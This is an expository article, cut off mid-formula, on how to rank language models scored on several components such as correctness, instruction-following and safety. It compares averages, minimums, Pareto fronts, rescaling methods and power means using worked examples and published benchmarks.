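# Judging a language model on several reward components: averages, weakest components and Pareto position

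## What it means to score a model on several components

People who evaluate a language model usually care about several properties of its responses. A response can be correct but ignore the format the user asked for, or follow every instruction but contain dangerous advice. Evaluators therefore score the model on the same prompts once for each property, and each score is a component. Published comparisons often rank models by the average of their components, but other ways of comparing the same scores can produce a different order.

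### Where component scores come from

Some components come from a reward model, a neural network that developers train on pairs of responses to give the one people preferred a higher score. The classical kind, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) compares with newer methods, outputs a single number, so any trade-off between properties happens inside the network. Other reward models output several numbers. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the models in *RM-Bench* (2024), gives each response a score for correctness and another for verbosity. Training such a model requires data with a rating for each attribute, as in *HelpSteer2* (2024), where people grade a response's coherence, for example, from 0 to 4. A score meant for one property can still reflect others. On mathematics and code, Nemotron's scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily, and *RM-Bench* concludes that the model does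 not separate correctness well from other factors in those areas.

A rubric judge is a second language model that decides whether a response satisfies each criterion on a written list. *ExecRubrics* (2026) defines the rubric score as the weighted sum of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of positive points. The score is therefore already an aggregate before it is averaged with anything else, and adding the criteria this way assumes that they contribute independently and linearly. An evaluator can also split one rubric into several components. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, every criterion is tagged with one of five axes, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Adding up the criteria within each axis gives five scores instead of one.

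Automatic checks don't need a model. A program runs the generated code against tests, compares a final answer with the known one, or counts words. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) uses IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

One evaluation can mix these instruments. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) give each mathematical solution three scores between 0 and 1. An automatic check marks the answer 0 or 1, a judge model rates the reasoning, and a formula gives a score based on length. The reasoning score is the mean of four ratings, for correctness of the steps, verification, clarity and efficiency, and in part of their work they split it into separate components. The number of components is therefore partly the evaluator's choice.

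Every component also needs a direction. The judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) asks for five ratings from 0 to 9 and states that higher is not always better, because complexity and verbosity describe a response and a model should not try to maximise them. An evaluator has to decide whether higher or lower is better for such a rating before using it, or leave it out of the comparison. In all the definitions below, higher means better.

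### What the scores are for

The most visible use of these scores is comparing models. *Certified Corruption Budgets* draws on a release of the capabilities leaderboard from HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford. That release covers 68 models, and someone choosing among them wants a ranking, or at least a shortlist.

Developers face a similar choice during training, when they save copies of the model at intervals (checkpoints) and must pick one to keep. *MOON* (2026) describes a small model trained for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, whose final checkpoint was selected on validation data. A later checkpoint may not be better on every component. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that training on a combined score can raise some components while another falls.

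Deciding on release is a different problem because there may be only one candidate, and even a model that beats weak rivals may not be good enough. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, give an example of a model that scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The mean of 0.79 suggests a competent system, but the lowest score is for factuality, which in many uses matters most for safety. A developer who bases release on the mean would ship this model, while one who looks at the lowest score would hold it back.

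### Four models and six definitions

In an invented example, four models answer the same 500 prompts. Each response gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for correctness, instruction-following and safety. Safety is pass or fail on each response, so a model's safety score is its pass rate.

| Model | Correctness | Instruction-following | Safety | Mean | Minimum | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
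| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.733 | 0.42 | yes |
| B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.730 | 0.72 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.710 | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.717 | 0.60 | yes |

The score vector of a model is the list of its component scores, kept apart. For a model $X$ with $K$ components,

$$s(X) = (s_1(X), \dots, s_K(X)),$$

where $s_k(X)$ is the average of component $k$ over all the prompts. Model A's score vector is (0.90, 0.88, 0.42).

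Scalar aggregation is any rule that turns this list into one number, in symbols a function $f$ from $K$ numbers to one. The weighted average is the familiar case:

$$f(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

With three equal weights, the weighted average is the ordinary mean in the table. A gain of 0.1 on one component then exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on another.

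The weakest component is the lowest entry in the list:

$$m(X) = \min_k s_k(X).$$

Taking the minimum score is also a scalar aggregation, though people sometimes describe it as an alternative to aggregating. The result depends only on the lowest score, so if A's correctness rose from 0.90 to 1.00, its minimum would stay at 0.42.

Dominance compares two models without producing a number for either. $X$ dominates $Y$ if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one:

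$$s_k(X) \ge s_k(Y) \text{ for all } k, \quad \text{and } s_k(X) > s_k(Y) \text{ for some } k.$$

B dominates C because it scores higher on all three components, by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. No other model in the table dominates another. A scores higher than B on two components but lower on safety, so neither dominates and the two are incomparable.

Treating "incomparable" as "tied" can hide real improvements. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first is clearly better than the third, and the second is incomparable with both. If incomparable programs counted as tied, the first would tie with the second and the second with the third, so the first and third would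 also have to tie, even though the first passes one more test. The same problem arises in the table, where A is incomparable with both B and C, and calling both pairs ties would make B and C equal.

The Pareto front is the set of compared models that no other compared model dominates:

$$P = \{X : \text{no compared model } Y \text{ dominates } X\}.$$

Here the Pareto front contains A, B and D. Whether a model is on the front depends on which other models are in the table. If B were removed, C would join the front with its scores unchanged.

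Balance describes how close together a model's component scores are. A simple measure is the distance between the highest and the lowest,

$$g(X) = \max_k s_k(X) - \min_k s_k(X),$$

with a small $g$ for a balanced model. The values are 0.48 for A, 0.33 for D, and 0.02 for both B and C. So C is exactly as balanced as B and worse on every component. Balance on its own is no merit, since a model that scored 0.10 on everything would have a perfect $g$ of zero.

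### Three verdicts on the same table

By the mean, the order is A, B, D, C. By the minimum, it is B, C, D, A, so the model that came first is now last. The front contains A, B and D and gives no order among them. (A's lead over B by the mean is 0.003, small enough that noise in the scores could account for it.)

C ranks last by mean and second by minimum, and it is not on the Pareto front. The minimum uses only each model's lowest score, so C's 0.70 places it above D's 0.60 and D's 0.93 on safety has no effect. The mean includes that 0.93, which raises D above C. Neither comparison with D affects whether C is on the front; C is off it only because B dominates it.

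These results are consistent because they answer different questions. The mean is the right summary for someone who would give up a point of safety for a point of correctness. The minimum suits someone for whom the worst property decides how useful the model is. The Pareto front suits someone who hasn't yet decided how to trade off the components and wants to drop only the models that another model matches or beats under every sensible rule for combining scores. A rule is sensible here if improving a component never lowers the result. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), a theoretical study of choosing among options with several payoffs, requires this of its aggregation rules, which include the weighted sum and the weighted minimum. Under any such rule, C can at best tie with B. The requirement doesn't settle whether A should rank above B, because some of these rules put A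 first and others put B first.

Jang and colleagues rank the components by importance in advance. They put correctness first, because good presentation cannot make up for a wrong answer. They interpret their results in that order and report the overall average only as a descriptive summary.

### Combining responses or combining averages

Each minimum in the table is the lowest of the component averages over the 500 prompts. An evaluator could instead take the lowest component score of each response and average those 500 minimums. The order of these steps can change the result a great deal, though it makes no difference for a weighted average.

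Suppose a model gives only two responses, scored (1, 0) and (0, 1) for correctness and safety. Each component averages 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But each response scores zero on one component, so the average of the minimums is 0. Both results are accurate, because the model is middling on each component on average but never gave a response that was both correct and safe.

In general, writing $r_{ik}$ for the score of response $i$ on component $k$ and $N$ for the number of responses,

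$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_k r_{ik} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ik}.$$

A response's lowest score is never higher than its score on any particular component, so the average of the lowest scores is never higher than the average of any component, including the weakest, which is the one with the lowest average. The average of the lowest scores equals the weakest component's average only when the same component is lowest, or tied for lowest, in every response.

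*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to score 406 turns of emotional-support conversation for task progress and relationship quality. The baseline model averaged 0.53 and 0.47, so the lower of its two averages is 0.47. The paper instead takes the lower score in each turn and averages those, which gives 0.37. The order of averaging also affects balance, since the two averages differ by only 0.06 while the scores within a turn differ by 0.26 on average. The model often did better on one component than the other, but which one varied from turn to turn, so averaging each component first cancels out most of the difference.

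With pass-or-fail checks, the minimum score of a response is 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. This can differ greatly from the share of checks passed. Yamashita and colleagues trained a policy to write a variant of FizzBuzz, a program that prints one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a combined word for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 had its own test. Partway through training with the share of passed tests as the reward, the programs passed 98.07% of tests on average, but almost none were fully correct because they had a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the only multiple of both numbers in the range.

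Whether to average over outcomes before or after combining the components depends on who bears the result. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares a policy that yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance and one that always yields (1, 1), using a rule that multiplies the two components. Leaving aside discounting over time, averaging first gives the gamble 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the steady policy 1. Multiplying first gives the gamble 0 and the steady policy 1, so the steady policy wins. Taking the minimum instead of the product also changes the winner, with 1.5 against 1 when averaging first and 0 against 1 when combining first. The survey recommends averaging first when the same user relies on the policy many times and the outcomes accumulate, and combining first when each episode serves a different user, such as a patient who goes through a treatment once. *It's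 a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) repeats the distinction and adds that both kinds of effect can occur within one problem. The second case seems more common for a chatbot, at least for safety, because a person who received a dangerous answer gains nothing from the safe but wrong answer that somebody else got.

The averages in the table aren't enough to determine how the four models compare response by response. B falls short of a perfect score by 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28. If those shortfalls always fall on different responses, they add up to 0.81, and B's average response-level minimum is 0.19. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 0.72. For A, the same calculation gives a range of 0.20 to 0.42. B leads A by 0.72 to 0.42 on the weakest component, but its average response-level minimum could be as much as 0.23 below A's (0.19 against 0.42). Checking this requires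 the scores of the individual responses. *Certified Corruption Budgets* notes that HELM publishes its outputs prompt by prompt, so this kind of check is possible there.

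## Putting the components on one scale and averaging them

A weighted average depends on each component's scale as well as its weight. Doubling one component's scores changes the ranking exactly as doubling its weight would, so the choice of weights only partly determines how much each component counts.

### Choosing a scale

The simplest option is to average the raw scores. This assumes that a difference of 0.1 matters equally on every component, which can be wrong even when all the scores run from 0 to 1. In the four-model example, a fall of 0.1 in safety means 50 more of the 500 responses were unsafe. If correctness is a judge's rating, the same fall could mean that every response got slightly worse.

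Components with different ranges need to be converted to a common scale before they are averaged. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on financial tasks that require calls to outside tools, and scores each model on nine metrics. A program computes three of them on a scale from 0 to 1, and a judge model rates the other six from 1 to 5. The benchmark divides the ratings by 5, so the worst rating becomes 0.2, while the worst program score is 0. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would use the whole range, but would also give the judged metrics a quarter more weight relative to the others. Recomputing the published table this way leaves all 13 models in the same order, although the last model's overall score drops from 0.412 to 0.290.

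Min-max scaling sets the worst compared model to 0 and the best to 1 on each component:

$$u_k(X) = \frac{s_k(X) - \min_Y s_k(Y)}{\max_Y s_k(Y) - \min_Y s_k(Y)}.$$

It assumes that the distance between the worst and the best model is worth the same on every component. A z-score measures how far a model lies from the average model, in standard deviations:

$$z_k(X) = \frac{s_k(X) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

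where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $k$ over the compared models. The assumption here is that one standard deviation is worth the same everywhere.

Both methods take their units from the models in the table, so adding a model changes the units for all the others. Suppose we add a fifth model, E, with scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.42. Every other model dominates E, so adding it should not affect the choice among A, B, C and D. The table ranks those four with equal weights.

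| Scale | Order without E | Order with E | Weight on raw safety without E | Weight on raw safety with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Min-max | A, B, C, D | D, B, C, A | 0.215 | 0.436 |
| z-scores | A, B, C, D | D, B, C, A | 0.216 | 0.408 |

Under min-max and z-scores, A falls from first to last and D rises from last to first. The last two columns show why. Dividing a component by its range is the same as dividing its weight by that range. Without E, the ranges are 0.30 for correctness, 0.26 for instruction-following and 0.51 for safety, so "equal" weights after min-max scaling amount to weights of 0.365, 0.421 and 0.215 on the raw scores. E widens the first two ranges to 0.80 and 0.78 but does not change the safety range, which doubles the weight on safety.

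A skewed component causes another problem for z-scores. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) ranked language models on performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, T5 had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 67.16, against 32.41 for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Yet the baseline had the higher average z-score, 0.10 against −0.07, even with half the weight on performance. T5 used so much memory that its penalty was as extreme as the baseline's penalty for poor accuracy. The baseline also scored a perfect 100 on fairness and robustness, because it ignores the input, so changing a name or adding a typo can't change its answer.

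Quantile scaling avoids outliers by replacing each score with the share of compared models that score no higher:

$$q_k(X) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{Y : s_k(Y) \le s_k(X)\},$$

where $n$ is the number of models. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) uses this kind of scale to find a compromise between many objectives, and points out that the result stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. It makes no difference, for example, whether someone reports a speed or its logarithm.

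Quantiles ignore the size of a gap. A leads B on correctness by 0.16 and B leads C by 0.04, but each lead counts as one step. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.75 and C and D tie at 0.50. Quantiles also still depend on which models are in the table. Adding E happens to preserve both ties, but adding a weaker variant of A, with scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.30, puts A ahead of B by 0.80 to 0.67, because the variant scores between them on two components. According to *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, someone who wanted to favour one objective would have to fill the reference set with points near that objective's best point, which is presumably unknown when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. But on a leaderboard the best scores are public, and near-copies can accumulate without anyone intending it, as with the three sizes of Qwen3.5 in FinTrace.

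The remaining option is to measure distance to a target, with units that come from outside the table. The evaluator fixes a score $l_k$ that is worth nothing and a target $t_k$ that is worth one full point:

$$v_k(X) = \frac{s_k(X) - l_k}{t_k - l_k}.$$

This assumes that moving from $l_k$ to $t_k$ is worth the same on every component. The evaluator has to justify the choice of $l_k$ and $t_k$, but adding a new model does not change them. If the range is 0.50 to 0.90 for correctness and instruction-following and 0.70 to 1.00 for safety, D scores highest with 0.439, followed by B with 0.414, C with 0.361 and A with 0.339.

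Many such scales cut off at zero, so any score below $l_k$ counts as zero. A's safety score of 0.42 would convert to −0.93 without the cut-off. Counting it as zero instead raises A's average to 0.65 and puts A first. The rule would then ignore most of A's safety shortfall, even though it looks stricter about safety.

### Weights that nobody chose

On any scale, a component affects the ranking in proportion to its weight times the spread of its scores. In FinTrace, the redundancy score measures how rarely a model repeats an identical tool call, and it ranges only from 0.906 to 1.000 across the 13 models. The score for choosing the right tools ranges from 0.109 to 0.896. Each has a nominal weight of one ninth, but moving from the lowest to the highest score adds 0.010 to the overall score for redundancy and 0.087 for tool choice. When Cao and colleagues left out redundancy, the ranking didn't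 change.

A small spread doesn't always need correcting. If nearly all models avoid duplicate calls, it seems right for the metric to have little effect on which one to prefer. Min-max scaling would stretch that range of 0.094 to a full point, and only Qwen-3.5-9B, which scored lowest on tool choice, would receive the full point. Cao and colleagues attribute the model's perfect efficiency scores to making very few calls, or the wrong ones.

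When two components measure the same thing, an equal-weight average counts it twice. In the four-model table, correctness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.996 across the models. This doesn't establish that they measure the same ability, because there are only four models and a model that is better in general will score higher on both. But if they do, equal weights give that ability two thirds of the total. Averaging the two into one component, and weighting it equally with safety, changes the order from A, B, D, C to D, B, C, A, because splitting or merging components changes how much weight each ability gets.

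Pooling test items does the same thing on a larger scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland et al., 2026) tests how ten models affect the people who talk to them, using 809 metrics from 26 source benchmarks. Positive metrics check that a helpful behaviour occurs, and negative metrics check that a harmful one does not. Each metric contributes the same number of simulated conversations, and the main score weights every conversation equally, so a source benchmark with more metrics gets more weight. Two source benchmarks, KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics, which gives them 52% of the weight among negative metrics. They would have 8% if each source benchmark counted equally.

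Archiwaranguprok and colleagues computed the average both ways. On the negative metrics, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second when conversations count equally, with a pass rate of 66.3%. When benchmarks count equally, its pass rate is 58.5% and it ranks fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. A broad benchmark may deserve more weight than a narrow one, but the number of metrics its designers wrote is a poor measure of its importance.

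Hidden weights can also come from the judge. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rubric scores in which a judge model assesses each criterion on a continuous scale. The score is the log-probability of the answer "yes" minus that of "no", so a confident judge produces large positive or negative numbers. For criterion $k$, let $\bar{D}_k^{+}$ be the average score of the responses that really satisfy the criterion, and $\bar{D}_k^{-}$ the average score of those that don't. The reward gain is the gap between the two averages:

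$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{+} - \bar{D}_k^{-}.$$

A criterion with weight $w_k$ then has an effective weight of $w_k \Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, the gains $\Delta_k$ averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of about 9.3. At equal nominal weights, a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below it.

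Rescaling every criterion so that all gains are equal made the averaged scores less accurate in tests by Fan and colleagues, even though they rescaled using the true labels, which an evaluator normally doesn't have. They measured accuracy as how often the averaged scores put a whole group of responses to one prompt in the correct order, with responses that satisfy more criteria ranked higher. Accuracy fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset, and from 14.87% to 12.39% on a second dataset with 16 criteria per prompt.

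To explain this, they split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}.$$

$B_{ij}$ is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria response $i$ satisfies. $G_{ij}$ comes from the unequal gains, and is positive when the criteria that only $i$ satisfies have higher gains than those that only $j$ satisfies. $E_{ij}$ is the judge's noise. Unequal gains cause errors. When $i$ was the better response, the scores ranked the pair correctly 99.00% of the time if $G_{ij}$ was positive and 86.44% if it was negative. Dividing by the gains removes $G_{ij}$ but makes $E_{ij}$ worse, because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise on that criterion.

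The proposed method clips the scores. It finds a typical low score and a typical high score within each group of responses and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end, so no single criterion can outweigh many others. Clipping raised accuracy from 75.30% to 77.22% on PointRubric and from 14.87% to 16.11% on the other dataset. But on PointRubric's test split with a stronger judge, equally weighted raw scores did slightly better than clipped ones (81.57% against 81.00%).

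These experiments rank single responses, so they don't settle how to rank models. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the noise, so equalising the gains may do less harm there. In the same study, replacing equal weights with PointRubric's importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the correct order in the test counts every criterion equally.

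### What the weights imply

Once the scales are fixed, the weights determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. If safety has weight $w_s$ and correctness has weight $w_c$, one point of safety adds as much to the average as $w_s/w_c$ points of correctness. Equal weights on the raw scores make one point count the same for every component.

A comes first in the original table because its leads over B of 0.16 on correctness and 0.15 on instruction-following add up to 0.31, slightly more than the 0.30 by which it trails B on safety. This ranking is easier to question when it is stated as a trade, in which the evaluator accepts 150 more unsafe responses out of 500 in return for those two leads.

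How much does the result depend on that rate? Let $w$ be the weight on safety, and let the other two components share the rest equally. The four averages are

$$A = 0.89 - 0.47w, \quad B = 0.735 - 0.015w, \quad C = 0.71, \quad D = 0.61 + 0.32w.$$

A and B are equal when $0.155 = 0.455w$, at a weight of about 0.341. B and D are equal when $0.125 = 0.335w$, at about 0.373. A wins below 0.341, B wins between the two values, and D wins above 0.373.

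| Weight on safety | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.710 | 0.674 | A |
| 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.717 | A |
| 0.360 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.725 | B |
| 0.400 | 0.702 | 0.729 | 0.710 | 0.738 | D |

Shifting a weight by less than 0.01 from equal weighting is enough to put B first. An evaluator who chose equal weights because no others seemed justified would probably accept 0.35 instead of 0.333, which is a larger shift. C never ranks first, because B dominates it.

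The range of safety weights for which B wins also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two components. The range is 0.348 to 0.400 if all the remaining weight goes to correctness, and 0.333 to 0.344 if it all goes to instruction-following.

### Estimating exchange rates from the models

Most evaluators don't know their exchange rates, so Ma and colleagues proposed estimating them from the models themselves. Their Dynascore uses an idea from economics, the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a consumer would give up for one more unit of another. They sort the models by performance and compare each model with the next one down. For each pair they divide the difference in some metric $M$ by the difference in performance, ignore the sign, and average the results:

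$$\text{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \left| \frac{M(x_i) - M(x_{i+1})}{\text{perf}(x_i) - \text{perf}(x_{i+1})} \right|.$$

Dividing $M$ by this rate converts it into points of performance. If the rate for saved memory is 0.5 gigabytes per point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The Dynascore is a weighted average of the converted metrics. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest, because equal weights would favour models that are fast and small but useless.

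In the four-model example, with correctness as performance, the three ratios for safety are 1.875, 0.25 and 2.2. Their average is 1.44, so a point of correctness is worth 1.44 points of safety. Removing C raises this rate to 1.69, even though B dominates C. E had a similar effect under min-max scaling. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a Dynascore changes as models join the leaderboard.

The more basic problem is that the rate describes the trade-offs among the models developers have built, and a hospital choosing a model may want a very different rate. The calculation assumes that all the models are equally useful to the user, so any loss on one metric must be worth the gain on another. When one model beats the next on both metrics, the method drops this assumption for that pair but still treats the gap as a trade-off.

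Ma and colleagues call their estimates a starting point and let users adjust the weights. When they shifted weight to speed and memory on a sentiment task, FastText, a small, older model, replaced T5 in third place. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) applies the Dynascore to search systems and lists it next to simpler options, such as setting a maximum cost and ranking the systems within it by accuracy. With those options, the user chooses a threshold instead of an exchange rate, which may be easier.

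### Models on the front that no weights select

Trying every possible set of weights might seem to give each model on the Pareto front a chance to win. It doesn't. Take three models with two components each: P scores (0.9, 0.3), Q scores (0.3, 0.9) and R scores (0.55, 0.55). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weight $w$ on the first component, their averages are

$$P = 0.3 + 0.6w, \quad Q = 0.9 - 0.6w, \quad R = 0.55.$$

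P and Q both score 0.6 at $w = 0.5$, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. R therefore scores at least 0.05 below the better of the two at every weight, even though it is the only one of the three without a very low component score.

This happens because a weighted average in effect compares R with every point on the straight line between P and Q, and the midpoint (0.6, 0.6) beats R on both components. In general, a model can win or tie under some set of weights unless a mixture of the other models beats it on every component. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a paper on the design of light and stiff structures, gives the corresponding condition for a continuous range of designs. Varying the weights can recover the whole front if the achievable results, together with everything worse, form a convex set,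 meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. No weights reach the parts of the front that curve inward.

This is an old result, which *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) credits to Das and Dennis (1997) and to Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004). A finer grid of weights doesn't help either. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) tested weighted sums on structural designs and concluded that more samples can't overcome the limitation. The fronts in that work were made of several outward-curving pieces but could still have a dent where two pieces met. A front of language models could have a similar dent if each model family has its own trade-off between two components.

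The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend to select extreme solutions, and calls their use problematic when the shape of the front isn't known in advance. In the four-model example, a weighted sum can only just select B. If B scored 0.02 lower on both correctness and instruction-following, it would still be on the front, but no weights would select it, because a mixture of 41% A and 59% D would beat it on every component.

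Whether this matters depends on how people will use the models. If a company can send half of its prompts to P and half to Q, it gets an average of 0.6 on both components, and R is the worse choice. If it has to pick one model, it can't use this mixture, and R may be the best option for someone who needs both properties. Other aggregation rules can select R. The geometric mean, a member of the power-mean family, gives P and Q 0.52 each and R 0.55.

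### How much real rankings depend on the weights

Cao and colleagues tested whether the FinTrace ranking depends on its equal weights. They removed each of the nine metrics in turn, gave the programmed and judged metrics equal total weight, gave the tool use, process and outcome groups equal total weight, and replaced the mean with the median. They compared each new ranking with the published one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was at least 0.974 every time, and the top three models stayed the same.

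With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means that exactly one pair changed places. The pairs that changed places were at most 0.013 apart in the published overall scores. Dropping step efficiency, for example, swaps KiMi-2.5 (0.643) and Qwen3.5-397B (0.639). Min-max scaling, recomputed from the published table, leaves all 13 models in the same order. Re-scoring with a different judge model had a larger effect than any of these changes, swapping two pairs, including second and third place.

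The ranking is stable partly because the metrics mostly agree, with Claude-Opus-4.6 scoring best on six of the nine. It is also stable because the variants stay fairly close to equal weights, and none gives a single metric more than a sixth of the total. GPT-5.4 has the highest score for factual correctness of the final answer, 3.00 against 2.65 for Claude-Opus-4.6. It would rank first overall if that metric got more than about 48% of the weight and the other eight shared the rest equally. Dynascore gives performance half the weight by default, and giving factual correctness the same share here would be enough. The published leader could therefore be the wrong choice for a user who cares mainly about correct answers.

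In ImpactBench, the order of two models on the positive metrics depends on which source benchmarks are included. GPT-5.6 Terra passes 75.1% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna 74.9%, but leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy puts Luna ahead. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also estimated how much the gap could vary with the choice of metrics, and the 95% interval ran from −1.3 to 1.7 points. On the negative metrics, Terra leads by 2.1 points and stays ahead when any one benchmark is removed, and the interval of 0.4 to 3.8 excludes zero.

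In both cases, changing the weights reorders models that are nearly tied, while models further apart are more likely to keep their order. Terra and Luna are 0.2 points apart, and the ten models span 15.9 points. The models that swapped in FinTrace were just as close, but they were in the middle and lower part of the table, where fewer readers would notice.

Components also differ in how closely they agree. In ImpactBench, the ranking of models on one source benchmark typically had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking on the rest for positive metrics, but for the financial benchmark the correlation was −0.57, meaning that models that did well elsewhere tended to do badly there. An average depends more on the weights when its components disagree this much, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that judgments based on it are almost always partly value judgments.

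### When an average is the right summary

An average is right when the evaluator knows how much a gain on one component is worth relative to the others, and the people affected accept those trade-offs. This is clearest when failures have known costs. Suppose an unsafe response costs a company three times as much as an incorrect one or one that ignores the instructions, and that the costs add up when a response fails in more than one way. If the scores are pass rates, the weights are 0.2 for correctness, 0.2 for instruction following and 0.6 for safety, and the model with the highest average, D at 0.802, has the lowest expected cost.

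The exchange rate must also hold over the whole range of scores. A weighted average gives the same credit for raising safety from 0.42 to 0.52 as for raising it from 0.88 to 0.98. If a company would never release a model with a safety pass rate below 0.9, the first improvement is worth nothing to it, and no set of weights can account for that.

An average also works when the components measure nearly the same thing. The weights then make little difference, and averaging reduces noise. If two judges rate the same property with independent errors of equal size, the error of their average is about 71% of either judge's error. Treating that average as one component when combining it with others keeps the property from counting twice.

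Evaluators often have a rough idea of the right weights but no exact numbers, and a range can be enough to choose a model. In the four-model example, A has the highest average whenever safety gets less than a third of the weight, and D does whenever safety gets more than 40%, however the other two components divide the rest. Someone who is sure that safety deserves at least half of the weight can therefore choose D without deciding on exact weights.

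## Reporting the weakest component

Many evaluators want a measure between the weighted average and the minimum, one that counts every score but gives low scores more weight than high ones. Some, like the MINT project, also train a model on the minimum.

### The power mean

To compute a power mean, raise each score to the power $p$, average the results, and then undo the power:

$$M_p(s) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

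At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the $K$-th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, $K$ divided by the sum of $1/s_k$. As $p$ falls further, the lowest score makes up more and more of the sum, and the result approaches the minimum. The scores must be positive, and at $p = 0$ or below a single score close to zero pulls the result towards zero.

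| $p$ | Name | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | 0.733 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.717 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.5 | | 0.714 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.709 | B, A, C, D |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.693 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.702 | B, C, D, A |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.648 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.689 | B, C, D, A |
| −5 | | 0.518 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.653 | B, C, D, A |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.420 | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.600 | B, C, D, A |

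B ranks first once $p$ falls below about 0.91. At the geometric mean ($p = 0$) and every lower $p$, the models rank in the same order as on the minimum, but the gaps differ. A trails B by 0.04 on the geometric mean, 0.08 on the harmonic mean and 0.30 on the minimum.

The trade-off between two components now depends on the model's scores, which can't happen in a weighted average with fixed weights. A small gain on component $k$ raises the power mean in proportion to $s_k^{\,p-1}$. Under the harmonic mean, a small gain in safety therefore raises A's score $(0.90/0.42)^2 \approx 4.6$ times as much as an equal gain in correctness, but raises D's only $(0.60/0.93)^2 \approx 0.4$ times as much.

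The geometric mean also solves part of the scaling problem. Doubling every model's score on one component multiplies all the geometric means by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Moving the zero point can still change the ranking, for example by converting ratings from 1 to 5 with $(r-1)/4$ instead of $r/5$.

### Weights for positions

An ordered weighted average, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988, attaches its weights to positions instead of components. The evaluator sorts each model's scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(K)}$, and computes

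$$\text{OWA}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, s_{(i)}.$$

Gilda and Gilda describe these weights by a pessimism parameter,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(K-i)\,w_i,$$

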